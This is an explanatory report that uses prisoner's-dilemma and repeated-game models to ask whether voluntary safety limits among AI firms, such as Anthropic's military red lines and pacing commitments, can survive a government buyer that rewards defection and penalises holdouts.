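# Can safety cooperation among AI firms survive when a powerful buyer rewards defection?

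## What is safety cooperation among AI firms, and how can a buyer reward leaving it?

Safety cooperation among AI firms means that competing developers keep to common limits on what they build, how fast they build it or what they let customers do with it. The firms are the few that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. A firm could often earn more by dropping a limit that its rivals still kept, so cooperation is fragile even when every firm wants it to last. A government can make it more fragile because it both buys AI and writes the laws the firms operate under. It can pay a firm for dropping a limit and make keeping one expensive.

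### Limits on use and limits on pace

Some limits apply to what a customer may do with a finished model. *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, an Oxford commentary by Brianna Rosen, says that the Trump administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions on use when the company won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Two of those restrictions later became famous. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that pick and attack targets with no human decision in between. A use that the firm refuses whatever the customer wants is called a red line. The two red lines did not cover most military work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the tasks the company already supported in a March 2026 statement, *Where things stand with the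 Department of War*.

Other limits apply before any customer sees the model, to how fast a firm improves its systems and how much effort it puts into making them safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for "pacing", in which companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them reliably do what people intend) and safeguard them against misuse, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan includes embedded evaluators, independent inspectors who work inside the company with an office, an access badge and a company laptop. Anthropic committed to admitting them whether or not other companies did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

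Firms face different pressures to drop red lines and limits on their pace. A red line is written into a contract, and the buyer who wants it removed can offer the firm money. No single party bargains over a firm's pace, and the pressure to go faster comes from the whole market and from foreign competitors. The state influences pace mostly through law and politics.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts include an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, and on February 26 Anthropic refused to accept it (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security and that excludes its products from covered defence systems. OpenAI, by contrast, accepted the clause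 with some negotiated safeguards. Anthropic sued in two courts, and by the end of September it had won against one designation in San Francisco and lost 2–1 in Washington over another with a different legal basis (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

### The prisoner's dilemma

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. They acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this situation a prisoner's dilemma, its usual name in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

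Take two firms. Each must decide, without a binding agreement and without knowing the other's choice, whether to restrain (keep the limit) or defect (drop it). Give each outcome a number that sums up everything the firm cares about, including revenue, reputation and its own exposure to an accident:

| | Firm B restrains | Firm B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
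| **Firm A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T, R, P and S. A firm that defects alone gets T = 5, because it picks up the business its rival turned away. If both firms show restraint, each gets R = 3. If both defect, neither gains an advantage and both carry the added risk, so each gets P = 1. A firm that shows restraint alone loses customers to its rival and gets S = 0.

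A does better by defecting whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B, so both firms defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Joint restraint is better for both firms but isn't an equilibrium of the single round, because either firm could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

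The numbers are invented, and in a single round only their order matters (T above R, R above P, P above S). That order may be wrong. Amodei has long argued that careful firms gain from being careful, a process he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Other companies, he writes, then became much more interested in that practice. If restraint brought a firm an extra 2.5 per round in talent and customers, whatever its rival chose, restraining would yield 5.5 against a restraining rival, where defecting yields 5, and 2.5 against a defecting rival, where defecting yields 1. Restraining would then be the better choice in both cases, so the firm would face no dilemma.

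So the size of that gain matters a lot, and the evidence for it is one executive's account of his own company's hiring. Amodei himself doesn't seem to think the gain is large enough, since he calls for legislation in the same essay, including speed limits on AI that improves itself, and argued in an earlier essay that common limits on pace would need coordination across the industry. For limits that would lose a firm serious money or time, the prisoner's dilemma looks like the better starting point.

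### Playing more than once

However, firms meet repeatedly, as contracts come up for renewal and new models appear every few months. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and they can see what happened before and respond to it. This changes the reasoning, because a firm that defects now may be worse off later when the others respond.

The discount factor, written δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a firm puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now, and a payoff of 3 in the round after that is worth 2.43. Impatience lowers δ, and so does doubt about whether there will be a next round. Such doubt matters in AI because a firm convinced that the coming year will settle the race for good has little reason to care about later rounds.

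The simplest way to deter defection is a strategy called grim trigger, in which a firm restrains itself until anyone defects, then defects forever after. Suppose both firms follow it and δ is 0.9. A firm that keeps restraining itself gets 3 in every round, for a discounted sum of 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30. A firm that breaks the limit gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because its rival never restrains itself again, for a sum of 5 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 14. Restraint is therefore the better choice. If δ is 0.2 and nothing else in the game changes, restraint is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25, so the limit collapses.

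If the firms are patient enough, a pair of grim-trigger strategies is an equilibrium, so joint restraint can last without a contract or a court to enforce it. But both firms always defecting is also an equilibrium, however patient they are, because neither gains by being the only one to show restraint. Joint restraint also depends on there being no known last round. If both firms knew which round was the last, they would defect in it because no later round would remain in which to punish them. They would then have no reason to show restraint in the round before, and by the same reasoning they would defect in every earlier round too.

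### What the state can add or take away

A state that wants a limit gone can change any of the four payoffs.

| Situation of the firm | Payoff without the state | The state's instrument | Payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It alone defects | 5 | Prize (b) | 5 + b |
| All defect | 1 | Continuing business (m) | 1 + m |
| It alone restrains | 0 | Holdout penalty (h) | 0 − h |
| All restrain | 3 | Penalty on joint restraint (q) | 3 − q |

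In a single round, both firms defect anyway, so the state would hardly need these instruments. They matter when rounds repeat, because the firms might otherwise keep to the limit.

The prize is whatever the buyer gives to the first firm that leaves the cooperation, typically the work that a refusing rival has lost. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal shortly after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, as Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million, which gives a rough idea of the sums involved, though access to a government customer may be worth more to a firm than the first contract.

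Continuing business is the revenue each supplier gets from the buyer once none of them holds out. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memorandum set out to put the all-lawful-uses clause into every contract within 180 days, as Rosen describes. When every supplier accepts the clause, none earns extra for doing so, but all keep their contracts. Although this is the least conspicuous of the four instruments, it can weaken grim trigger, which deters defection with the prospect of every firm getting only 1 per round afterward. If steady government revenue raises that payoff to 2 or 2.5, the deterrent loses much of its force.

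A holdout penalty goes beyond the loss of the contract. The supply chain risk designation is the obvious case, and the size of the penalty depended on how broadly the designation was read. Hegseth first announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which would have cut the company off from much of American industry. By Amodei's account, the formal letter covered only the use of Claude, Anthropic's model, as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. More than a week before the negotiating deadline, a senior defence official had told Axios that the Pentagon would "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand", a remark that Duffy quotes as evidence of retaliation. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the judge in San Francisco also found "unlawful retaliation". The appeals court majority in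 Washington, ruling on the other designation, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude's continued use. The Pentagon's motive makes little difference to a rival working out what it would lose by refusing, because the loss is h in either case.

The penalty on joint restraint falls on firms when they all keep the limit. Its most likely source is antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing not to compete. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that paying subscribers sued the four firms over what they called an illegal agreement, six days after several AI leaders publicly backed a slowdown in September 2026. Private citizens brought the suit, but the state supplies the law behind it and could lower the risk by granting the "narrow waiver" for safety conversations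 that Amodei had requested. President Trump instead rejected the calls for regulation and spoke of a "conspiracy". However, the government does not treat every common limit alike. Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord had recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. For some kinds of restraint, the penalty q may be close to zero, or even negative, which would make it a subsidy.

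### Who should set the limits?

Anthropic describes its red lines as safety measures. It argued that fully autonomous weapons, without proper oversight, cannot match the judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails they would need don't yet exist. Amodei wrote that the company's two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military.

The Pentagon holds that an elected government, acting within the law, decides how its armed forces use what they buy. This position has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off funds and courts can stop an unlawful programme, but nobody elected the board of an AI company. The line between a usage area and an operational decision is also less clear than Anthropic suggests. Someone has to judge whether a particular targeting system counts as fully autonomous, and if the vendor's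 contract depends on the answer, the vendor acquires an interest in military decisions whether or not it wants one. Even sharp critics of the designation partly agree. Duffy writes that a company's terms of service should not draw the legal boundaries of AI in war, and Rosen writes that contracts are no substitute for proper governance.

But both critics want Congress to do the job, which exposes a weakness in the phrase "all lawful uses", because the law has gaps. Rosen points out that the requirement to test lethal autonomous weapons rigorously before deployment is internal Pentagon policy, not statute, so the department that promises to obey it can also rewrite it. A buyer's right to choose what it buys also doesn't obviously settle how it may treat a seller who declines. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and reopened the bidding, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another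 provider. Much of the quarrel is over the penalty, h, rather than whether the Pentagon may buy elsewhere.

Shopping elsewhere only works if another supplier will sell. If every capable firm kept the same red line, they would all refuse the government, and its complaint would be much stronger than one about a single stubborn vendor, because suppliers who jointly withhold something customers want can look very much like a cartel. The subscribers' lawsuit also distinguishes joint decisions from independent ones. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", but not to a company slowing down by its own decision.

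Economists use the same table of payoffs to study price-fixing. Two firms that keep their prices high get 3 each, but a firm that undercuts the other gets 5. In that case defection benefits customers, and competition authorities actively encourage it. "Defection" therefore means only that a firm drops a shared limit while others keep it. Whether that harms the public depends on whether the limit protected anyone, which the payoffs don't show because they cover only the firms. Whether a firm has defected at all can also be disputed. OpenAI claimed that its Pentagon deal secured every safety term Anthropic had sought, plus further guardrails. If those terms hold in practice, OpenAI accepted the government's clause without giving up the limits.

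## How large a reward breaks a repeated agreement?

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two firms that both play grim trigger keep their limit when δ is 0.9 and drop it when δ is 0.2. The lowest δ at which firms still do better by keeping the limit is somewhere between these values. The higher this threshold is, the more patient the firms have to be, so a simple measure of the effect of a state's reward or penalty on an agreement is how far it raises the threshold.

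### Finding the threshold

Suppose both firms follow grim trigger and one of them considers defecting now. If it keeps restraining itself, it gets R − q in this round and in every later one. A payoff of x in every round, starting now, has a discounted sum of x / (1 − δ), so restraint is worth:

(R − q) / (1 − δ)

If the firm defects, it gets T + b once. Its rival defects from the next round on, which leaves the firm with P + m per round from then on. Defection is therefore worth:

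T + b + δ(P + m) / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns that condition into:

R − q ≥ (1 − δ)(T + b) + δ(P + m)

Collecting the terms in δ then gives the threshold:

δ ≥ (T + b − R + q) / (T + b − P − m)

The numerator is what the firm gains in the round when it defects. The denominator is how far its payoff later falls, from what it got as the only defector to what each firm gets once all have defected. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive the same condition for a game with no state in it. This report adds the terms b, m and q, and nobody has tested the extended formula itself.

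| State's terms | Fraction | Lowest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/4 | 0.5 |
| b = 4 | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| b = 4, m = 1 | 6/7 | 0.857 |
| b = 4, m = 2 | 6/6 | None below 1 |
| b = 4, q = 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |

The formula assumes that the buyer pays the prize only once, to the first firm that defects. A buyer would have good reason to set this limit, because if it paid the prize every time, the firms could profit by taking turns to defect. With b = 4, a lone defector gets 9 and its rival gets 0, for a combined 9, compared with a combined 6 when both show restraint.

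### A prize and a steady income

A prize of 4, which is large next to the other payoffs, raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. A prize of 100 would raise it to 102/104, or about 0.98. No prize, however large, can raise it to 1, because the firm collects the prize once but loses the benefits of cooperation in every later round. Sufficiently patient firms can therefore keep cooperating despite any single prize. But firms may not be this patient in practice. With yearly rounds, a δ of 0.98 means that a firm discounts next year's payoff by only 2%, including any discount for the chance that there will be no next round.

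Continuing business can break the agreement even without the prize. When m is 2, each firm gets 1 + 2 = 3 per round after the agreement collapses, the same as while it held. A defector then loses nothing in later rounds under grim trigger, so patience doesn't help. With b = 0, a firm that defects gets 5 once and 3 in every later round, compared with 3 in every round if it restrains itself. The penalty on joint restraint has a similar effect because it lowers what each firm gets while the agreement holds. Restraint can last only if m + q is less than R − P, which is 2 in this example, so m = 1 and q = 1 would also end it.

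The same formula gives the prize a buyer would need to break the agreement. At δ = 0.9 and with no other terms, the agreement survives any prize up to 16. That limit falls to 7 if each firm can also expect continuing business of 1 per round, or to 6 if joint restraint costs each firm 1 per round instead. Continuing business of 1 per round lowers the prize the buyer needs by 9 because, at δ = 0.9, an income of 1 per round starting next round is worth 9 today.

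The variable m represents continuing business, not a bribe. A government provides such business whenever it buys useful services from several suppliers at a fair price, even if it has never considered their safety agreements, and most people would want it to buy from several suppliers. In the model, this ordinary procurement weakens restraint more than a very large one-off award does, even if nobody intends it to.

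The terms of the prize also favour the buyer, because only a firm that defects alone receives it. If the offer is large enough to make restraint unprofitable and both firms defect in the same round, the buyer owes neither of them the prize.

### Could a harsher punishment save the agreement?

Folk theorems are general results about which outcomes repeated play can sustain. The version closest to grim trigger is in Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). It shows that players who discount the future little enough can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the single round. They do this by agreeing to return to that equilibrium permanently after any deviation.

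The buyer's prize leaves this condition intact, because joint restraint still gives each firm more than joint defection does. The prize only raises the patience required. Continuing business and the penalty on joint restraint can make the condition fail. Once P + m is at least as large as R − q, the firms no longer prefer the agreement to its collapse, and the theorem no longer applies.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a stronger result by allowing harsher punishments. The other players hold a deviator to the lowest payoff they can force on it for a limited time, rather than returning to the single-round equilibrium, and anyone who fails to take part in the punishment is punished next. In many games this sustains outcomes that Friedman's method can't. It doesn't help here because a firm can secure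 P + m by defecting, whatever its rival does. The rival can't push the firm's payoff any lower, so grim trigger is already the harshest punishment available inside the game. To punish a defector more harshly, firms would have to act outside the contest for the government's business.

Fudenberg and Maskin also show that cooperation can appear or vanish abruptly. In their prisoner's dilemma, constant defection is the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2, and joint cooperation becomes possible at exactly 1/2. A buyer could therefore raise its offer to AI firms several times with no visible effect, then end their agreement with a small further increase.

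### The fear of being left alone

The holdout penalty, h, does not appear in the threshold because the calculation assumes a rival who is certain to keep the limit until someone breaks it. Against such a rival, a firm never restrains alone, so it doesn't matter how badly the state treats lone holdouts. But no firm can be certain of its rival, who may have settled on always defecting, which is also an equilibrium.

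Say the firm believes that its rival follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise defects in every round. It has to choose between grim trigger and constant defection itself. If the rival turns out to follow grim trigger, restraint beats defection by the difference between the two sums above, which can be called A:

A = (R − q) / (1 − δ) − (T + b) − δ(P + m) / (1 − δ)

If the rival defects, the firm that tried restraint has one bad round and then defects as well. It gets S − h in that round where it could have had P + m, so its loss, L, is:

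L = (P + m) − (S − h)

Restraint is worth trying when pA ≥ (1 − p)L, that is, when p ≥ L / (A + L).

In this example, δ = 0.8 and S = 0. With no buyer, A is 15 − 5 − 4 = 6 and L is 1, so to restrain itself a firm needs to be only 1/7, or about 14%, sure that its rival will hold. A prize of 4 cuts A to 2 and raises the required confidence to 33%. If the state adds a holdout penalty of 3, L rises from 1 to 4 and the required confidence doubles to 67%. The threshold for δ is 0.75 with or without the penalty, so at δ = 0.8 restraint remains an equilibrium in all three cases. But a firm that thought its rival slightly more likely than not to hold would restrain itself if there were only a prize, and defect if there were also a penalty.

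The rival makes the same calculation. It knows that the penalty makes the first firm more nervous and so more likely to defect, which makes the rival more likely to defect too. Two firms that both want the limit can end up abandoning it in this way. As with the prize, the state may never have to carry out its threat, because if both firms give in, there is no lone holdout to penalise.

Game theorists call cooperation "risk dominant" if a player would choose it while believing that the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Restraint is risk dominant with the prize alone, because the firm then needs only a 33% chance that the other will cooperate, but not once the holdout penalty is added.

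### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have studied whether confidence matters as much as the calculation implies by having people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Usually, a computer decides at random after each round whether the game continues, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The chance of another round serves as δ.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran such games with 266 New York University undergraduates. A lone defector got 50 points, a lone cooperator got 12, and each player got 25 if both defected. If both cooperated, each got 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the version. The chance of another round was 1/2 or 3/4, which made six versions. Each student played between 23 and 77 complete games of a single version, with a new randomly chosen partner for each game. The table shows the share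 of cooperative choices in the first rounds of all these games. "Confidence needed" is the minimum p above.

| Chance of another round | Points for joint cooperation | Threshold for δ | Confidence needed | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | None suffices | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 72% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 38% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 81% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 27% | 61% |
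| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 16% | 85% |

Five of the six versions meet the threshold, but in two of those five only about a fifth to a quarter of choices were cooperative. In those two, players needed to be more than 70% sure that their partner would cooperate. With practice, cooperation fell where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, from 31% in games that began within a student's first ten rounds of play to 22% in games that began about a hundred rounds later. Where it was also risk dominant, it rose from 47% to 71%, although in three of the nine risk-dominant sessions it ended lower than it began.

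Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey found the same pattern across 15 papers and 2,415 participants. By the seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it could not. Where it could, cooperation rates varied widely between experiments and were high only when conditions strongly favoured cooperation. When cooperation was possible in equilibrium but not risk dominant, people behaved much as they do in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

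One experiment in the survey, by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo, comes close to a direct test of the holdout penalty. On a scale where joint cooperation gives each player 3 and joint defection gives each 1, a lone defector got 5, the same as in the example with no buyer, but a lone cooperator got −15. The chance of another round was 0.75, well above the threshold, which was still 0.5. Cooperation was therefore an equilibrium, but it stayed very low. The belief formula accounts for this, because a player would have needed to be 80% sure that the other would cooperate. Only 20 people took part, so the experiment is weak evidence on its own, but the survey's statistical analysis of all the experiments also found that a larger loss for the lone cooperator reduces cooperation.

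Two firms with no buyer would need 14% confidence, which is close to the version in the table with 85% cooperation. Two firms facing both the prize and the holdout penalty would need 67%, close to the version with 19%. The order of these results probably carries over to firms better than the percentages do. The students earned about $26 each and played anonymously. Heads of AI companies know each other, make public commitments and employ people who would object to breaking them, all of which could raise confidence well above that of strangers. But the students knew the exact payoffs and the exact chance of another round, and firms know neither.

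Confidence also changes with experience. In the survey's data, participants were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their partner in the previous game had done so, even though they usually had a new partner. If firms learn similarly, one supplier's concession to the government could weaken agreements that supplier never joined.

### When the stakes are temporarily high

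So far every round has been the same size, but government contracts vary enormously. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) analyzes how such variation affects a cartel. In the model, a few firms use grim trigger to keep prices high. Demand varies from period to period, and the firms see its current level before they set their prices. A firm that undercuts the others during a boom wins an unusually large volume of sales. The punishment comes later, when demand will on average be back to normal, so it is no larger than at any other time. The agreement is therefore hardest to sustain when demand is highest.

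With the payoffs used above, δ = 0.8 and no buyer, a firm that defects gains 2 now but loses 2 in every later round, a loss worth 8 today, so the agreement holds easily. If one round is k times the usual size and later rounds are unchanged, defecting in that round gains the firm 2k, while the later loss is still worth 8. The agreement therefore fails if that round is more than four times the usual size.

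A cartel can survive a boom that it sees coming. In the model, it lowers its price during the boom just enough to remove the temptation to defect, then raises it again later. Open price wars break out only if the firms can't adjust prices this finely and have to choose between full collusion and full competition. Firms could weaken a safety limit in a similar way. If they had jointly ruled out fully autonomous weapons and a very large contract came up, they might settle for requiring a certain standard of testing, and an outsider would see a weaker limit rather than a broken one. Some limits are harder to weaken partially, though; it is hard to think of a halfway version of refusing to let inspectors be sent away.

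The historical evidence for the theory is suggestive but mixed. The working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), draws on the cartel that ran grain traffic between Chicago and New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, the three years with the largest rail shipments. This is weak evidence, because low prices attract traffic and the price wars could have caused the large shipments. Stronger evidence is that the Straits of Mackinac, on the competing water route, stayed closed longer than usual in those years, which pushed grain onto the railways whatever they charged. But the straits were closed for as many days in 1883 as in 1884, and 1883 had no price war. American carmakers fit the theory better, since they seem to have competed on price in the boom year of 1955 and colluded in the slower years on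 either side. Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen, in *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, studied many industries and found little support for price wars in booms or in recessions. Prices in high-margin industries did tend to move against the business cycle, however, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts.

### A buyer that makes its own boom

Rotemberg and Saloner's booms come from outside the industry. A large enough customer can create one by saving up its orders, and Snyder (1996), in *A dynamic theory of countervailing power*, built a model of how this works. A buyer needs one unit of a good per period and can get it from any of N sellers. It may also wait and order several units together, but waiting is costly, because each period of delay reduces the value of a postponed unit to a fraction θ of what it was. Sellers can charge the most the buyer is willing to pay, and keep doing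 so, only if:

δ ≥ (N − 1) / (N − θ)

With two sellers, the threshold for δ is 0.5 if a delayed purchase is worthless to the buyer (θ = 0) and 0.8 if θ = 0.75. At θ = 0.75, a very long backlog is worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² and so on, or 4 units. A seller that undercuts takes all 4, and after that the sellers compete away their profits. A seller that sticks to the agreed price gets half of the backlog and half of all later sales. Sticking to the price is worthwhile only if those later sales are worth at least 4 units in total, and at δ = 0.8 they are worth exactly 4. As a delayed purchase keeps nearly all its value and θ approaches 1, the threshold also approaches 1.

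In the model's equilibrium, the buyer never builds up a backlog. Sellers that are not patient enough to hold the top price charge less from the start, so the buyer has no reason to wait. Anyone looking for evidence of this pressure in purchasing records might find only regular orders at moderate prices.

Snyder's opening example is a military purchase, taken from the economists Scherer and Ross. In 1955 and 1956, the five American makers of the antibiotic tetracycline all quoted the Veterans Administration the same price, $19.1884 per bottle of a hundred capsules, on orders of up to 30,000 bottles. In October 1956 the Armed Services Medical Procurement Agency made its first purchase, of 94,000 bottles. Two firms kept to the old price, while Bristol-Myers bid $18.97 and Lederle bid $11.00, a cut of 43%. A single purchase can't rule out other explanations, such as eagerness to win a new customer,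 but the order was very large and the firms had no assurance of another like it, as the theory requires. Snyder (1998) later applied Rotemberg and Saloner's reasoning to markets with buyers of different sizes.

Few people would side with the drug companies. The agency used its size to break up a suspiciously uniform price, and the taxpayer benefited. A government that used its size to break up a joint refusal by AI suppliers could say, with some justification, that it was doing the same thing.

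### Large and rare defence awards

Snyder lists defence procurement among the fields where saving up orders may serve a strategic purpose. A defence ministry buying AI could combine several programmes into one contract, or let smaller contracts lapse and replace them with a single competition. If the combined contract is much larger than anything the firms expect to compete for afterwards, it is a boom of the kind Rotemberg and Saloner describe, and the fourfold limit worked out above roughly indicates how large a contract an otherwise solid agreement could survive.

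A large award can break an agreement even if equally large ones follow on a regular schedule, because the wait between them may be too long. Multiplying every payoff by five leaves the threshold unchanged, since the formula is a ratio, but a longer wait between rounds lowers δ. Suppose a firm values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, and the buyer offers a prize of 4, in proportion to the other payoffs, which makes the threshold 0.75. With an award every year, δ is 0.9 and the agreement holds. It also holds with an award every two years, when δ is 0.81, but fails with one every three years, when δ is 0.73. With one every five years, δ is 0.59. Firms that want to keep a common limit would therefore prefer the government to buy often and in small amounts.

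AI companies have an advantage when an armed force believes it is racing a foreign rival, because it can't easily put off buying AI. In Snyder's terms, it has a low θ and a weak threat to wait. Snyder also extends the model to several buyers and finds that a buyer's leverage depends on its share of the sellers' whole market, since a seller that undercuts for one customer risks its profits from all the others. The Pentagon is one of many customers for the large AI companies, but that protects a common limit only if the other firms would respond to a concession on military use in their dealings with everyone else. Rivals' responses reach other customers automatically in a price war, but they may not when a firm abandons a red line.

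## Can rivals detect and punish a firm that defects?

Grim trigger deters defection only if the other firms notice the defection and carry out their threat. Both conditions were assumptions in the calculations so far. But AI firms train their models in private, some government contracts are classified, and most ways of punishing a rival would also hurt the firm doing the punishing.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

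A threat is credible if the firm that made it would still want to carry it out after the defection. Dilip Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, worked out the harshest credible threats. His "optimal penal code" has one plan for normal times and one punishment plan for each player. If a player departs from the current plan, its own punishment starts from the beginning. As in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, this applies to a player that refuses to help punish another. Abreu proved that if any credible strategies can sustain an outcome, a code of this kind can too. For a cartel, the best punishment may be one period of ruinous overproduction followed by a return to the agreed output. The firms accept the bad period because skipping it would bring on another.

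In the two-firm game, where grim trigger is already the harshest punishment, such a code adds no deterrence. But grim trigger deters less if the firms can renegotiate. At δ = 0.8, two firms stuck in permanent defection can each expect 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. If they forgave each other, they could each expect 15. Both would want to return to cooperation, and a firm that foresees this has much less to fear from defecting. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, turned this objection into a test. An agreement fails if it ever puts the players on a path when all of them would prefer another path in the same agreement. Grim trigger fails because both firms would prefer its cooperative path to permanent defection.

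The test is easier to pass if the punisher gains from punishing. Suppose a defector must do penance by keeping the limit for one round while its rival drops it, after which both return to restraint. At δ = 0.8, the punisher gets 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17, more than the 15 from restraint, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. The defector gets 0 + 0.8 × 15 = 12 if it submits. If it refuses, it gets 1 now and faces the same penance a round later, for a total of 1 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.6, so it submits. Defecting in the first place yields 5 + 0.8 × 12 = 14.6, slightly less than the 15 from restraint. If the buyer offers a prize of 4, the penance must last four rounds to deter defection. If the buyer also provides continuing business worth 1 per round, no length works, because the defector would refuse any penance long enough to deter it.

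In defence contracting, penance would require a firm that won work by dropping a red line to give up that work and let its rival take it on the same terms. A board seems unlikely to agree to this. The buyer would have a willing supplier throughout, and a competition lawyer might well call the arrangement bid-rigging.

### What AI firms could do to a defector

The obvious way to punish a defector is to drop the limit too. A firm can do this alone, and it removes the defector's advantage, but the firm also gives up the protection it wanted from the limit. If the limit concerned pace, the firm runs a greater risk of an accident. If it was a red line, the government gains a second willing supplier. Unlike a price war among price-fixers, which hurts only the firms and benefits their customers, this punishment also harms the public that the agreement was meant to protect.

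A firm could also punish a defector by no longer sharing safety findings with it, such as new ways to trick a model into helping with a weapon, or tests that reveal dangerous abilities. The defector would then have to do this research itself. But the punisher would lose whatever the defector used to share in return. A badly protected rival also endangers the whole industry, since one disaster could lead to public anger and hasty laws that affect every firm. And because firms publish much of their safety research, withholding it from one company would often mean withholding it from all of them.

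Public criticism is the easiest punishment for rivals to impose. The defector may lose some recruits and customers, but only if those people care about the defection and believe the criticism, and they have reason to discount complaints from a competitor. When the defector has merely accepted a government's terms, criticizing the firm also means criticizing the government, which can respond with a holdout penalty.

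### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Two leading firms have written policies that tie their own safeguards to what rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires any model that reaches what the company calls High capability to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. If another developer releases a system that capable without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

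Anthropic changed its policy more deeply. The first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to an analysis from a research centre, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A rewrite in February 2026 removed that commitment. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, in effect since July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The company argues that the overall risk depends on several developers. If a careful one paused while the rest went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from a stricter standard that it recommends for the whole industry. It commits itself to something like that standard only in certain situations, which an appendix on competitors sets out:

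| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
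| A competitor has a markedly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

A model counts as highly capable if, roughly, it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or if AI seems to be doubling the rate of AI progress. The appendix allows Anthropic to be more cautious than this, and in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

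Anthropic's incentives may have changed less than the text of its policy. The person who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. People had nonetheless got the impression that the company couldn't back out.

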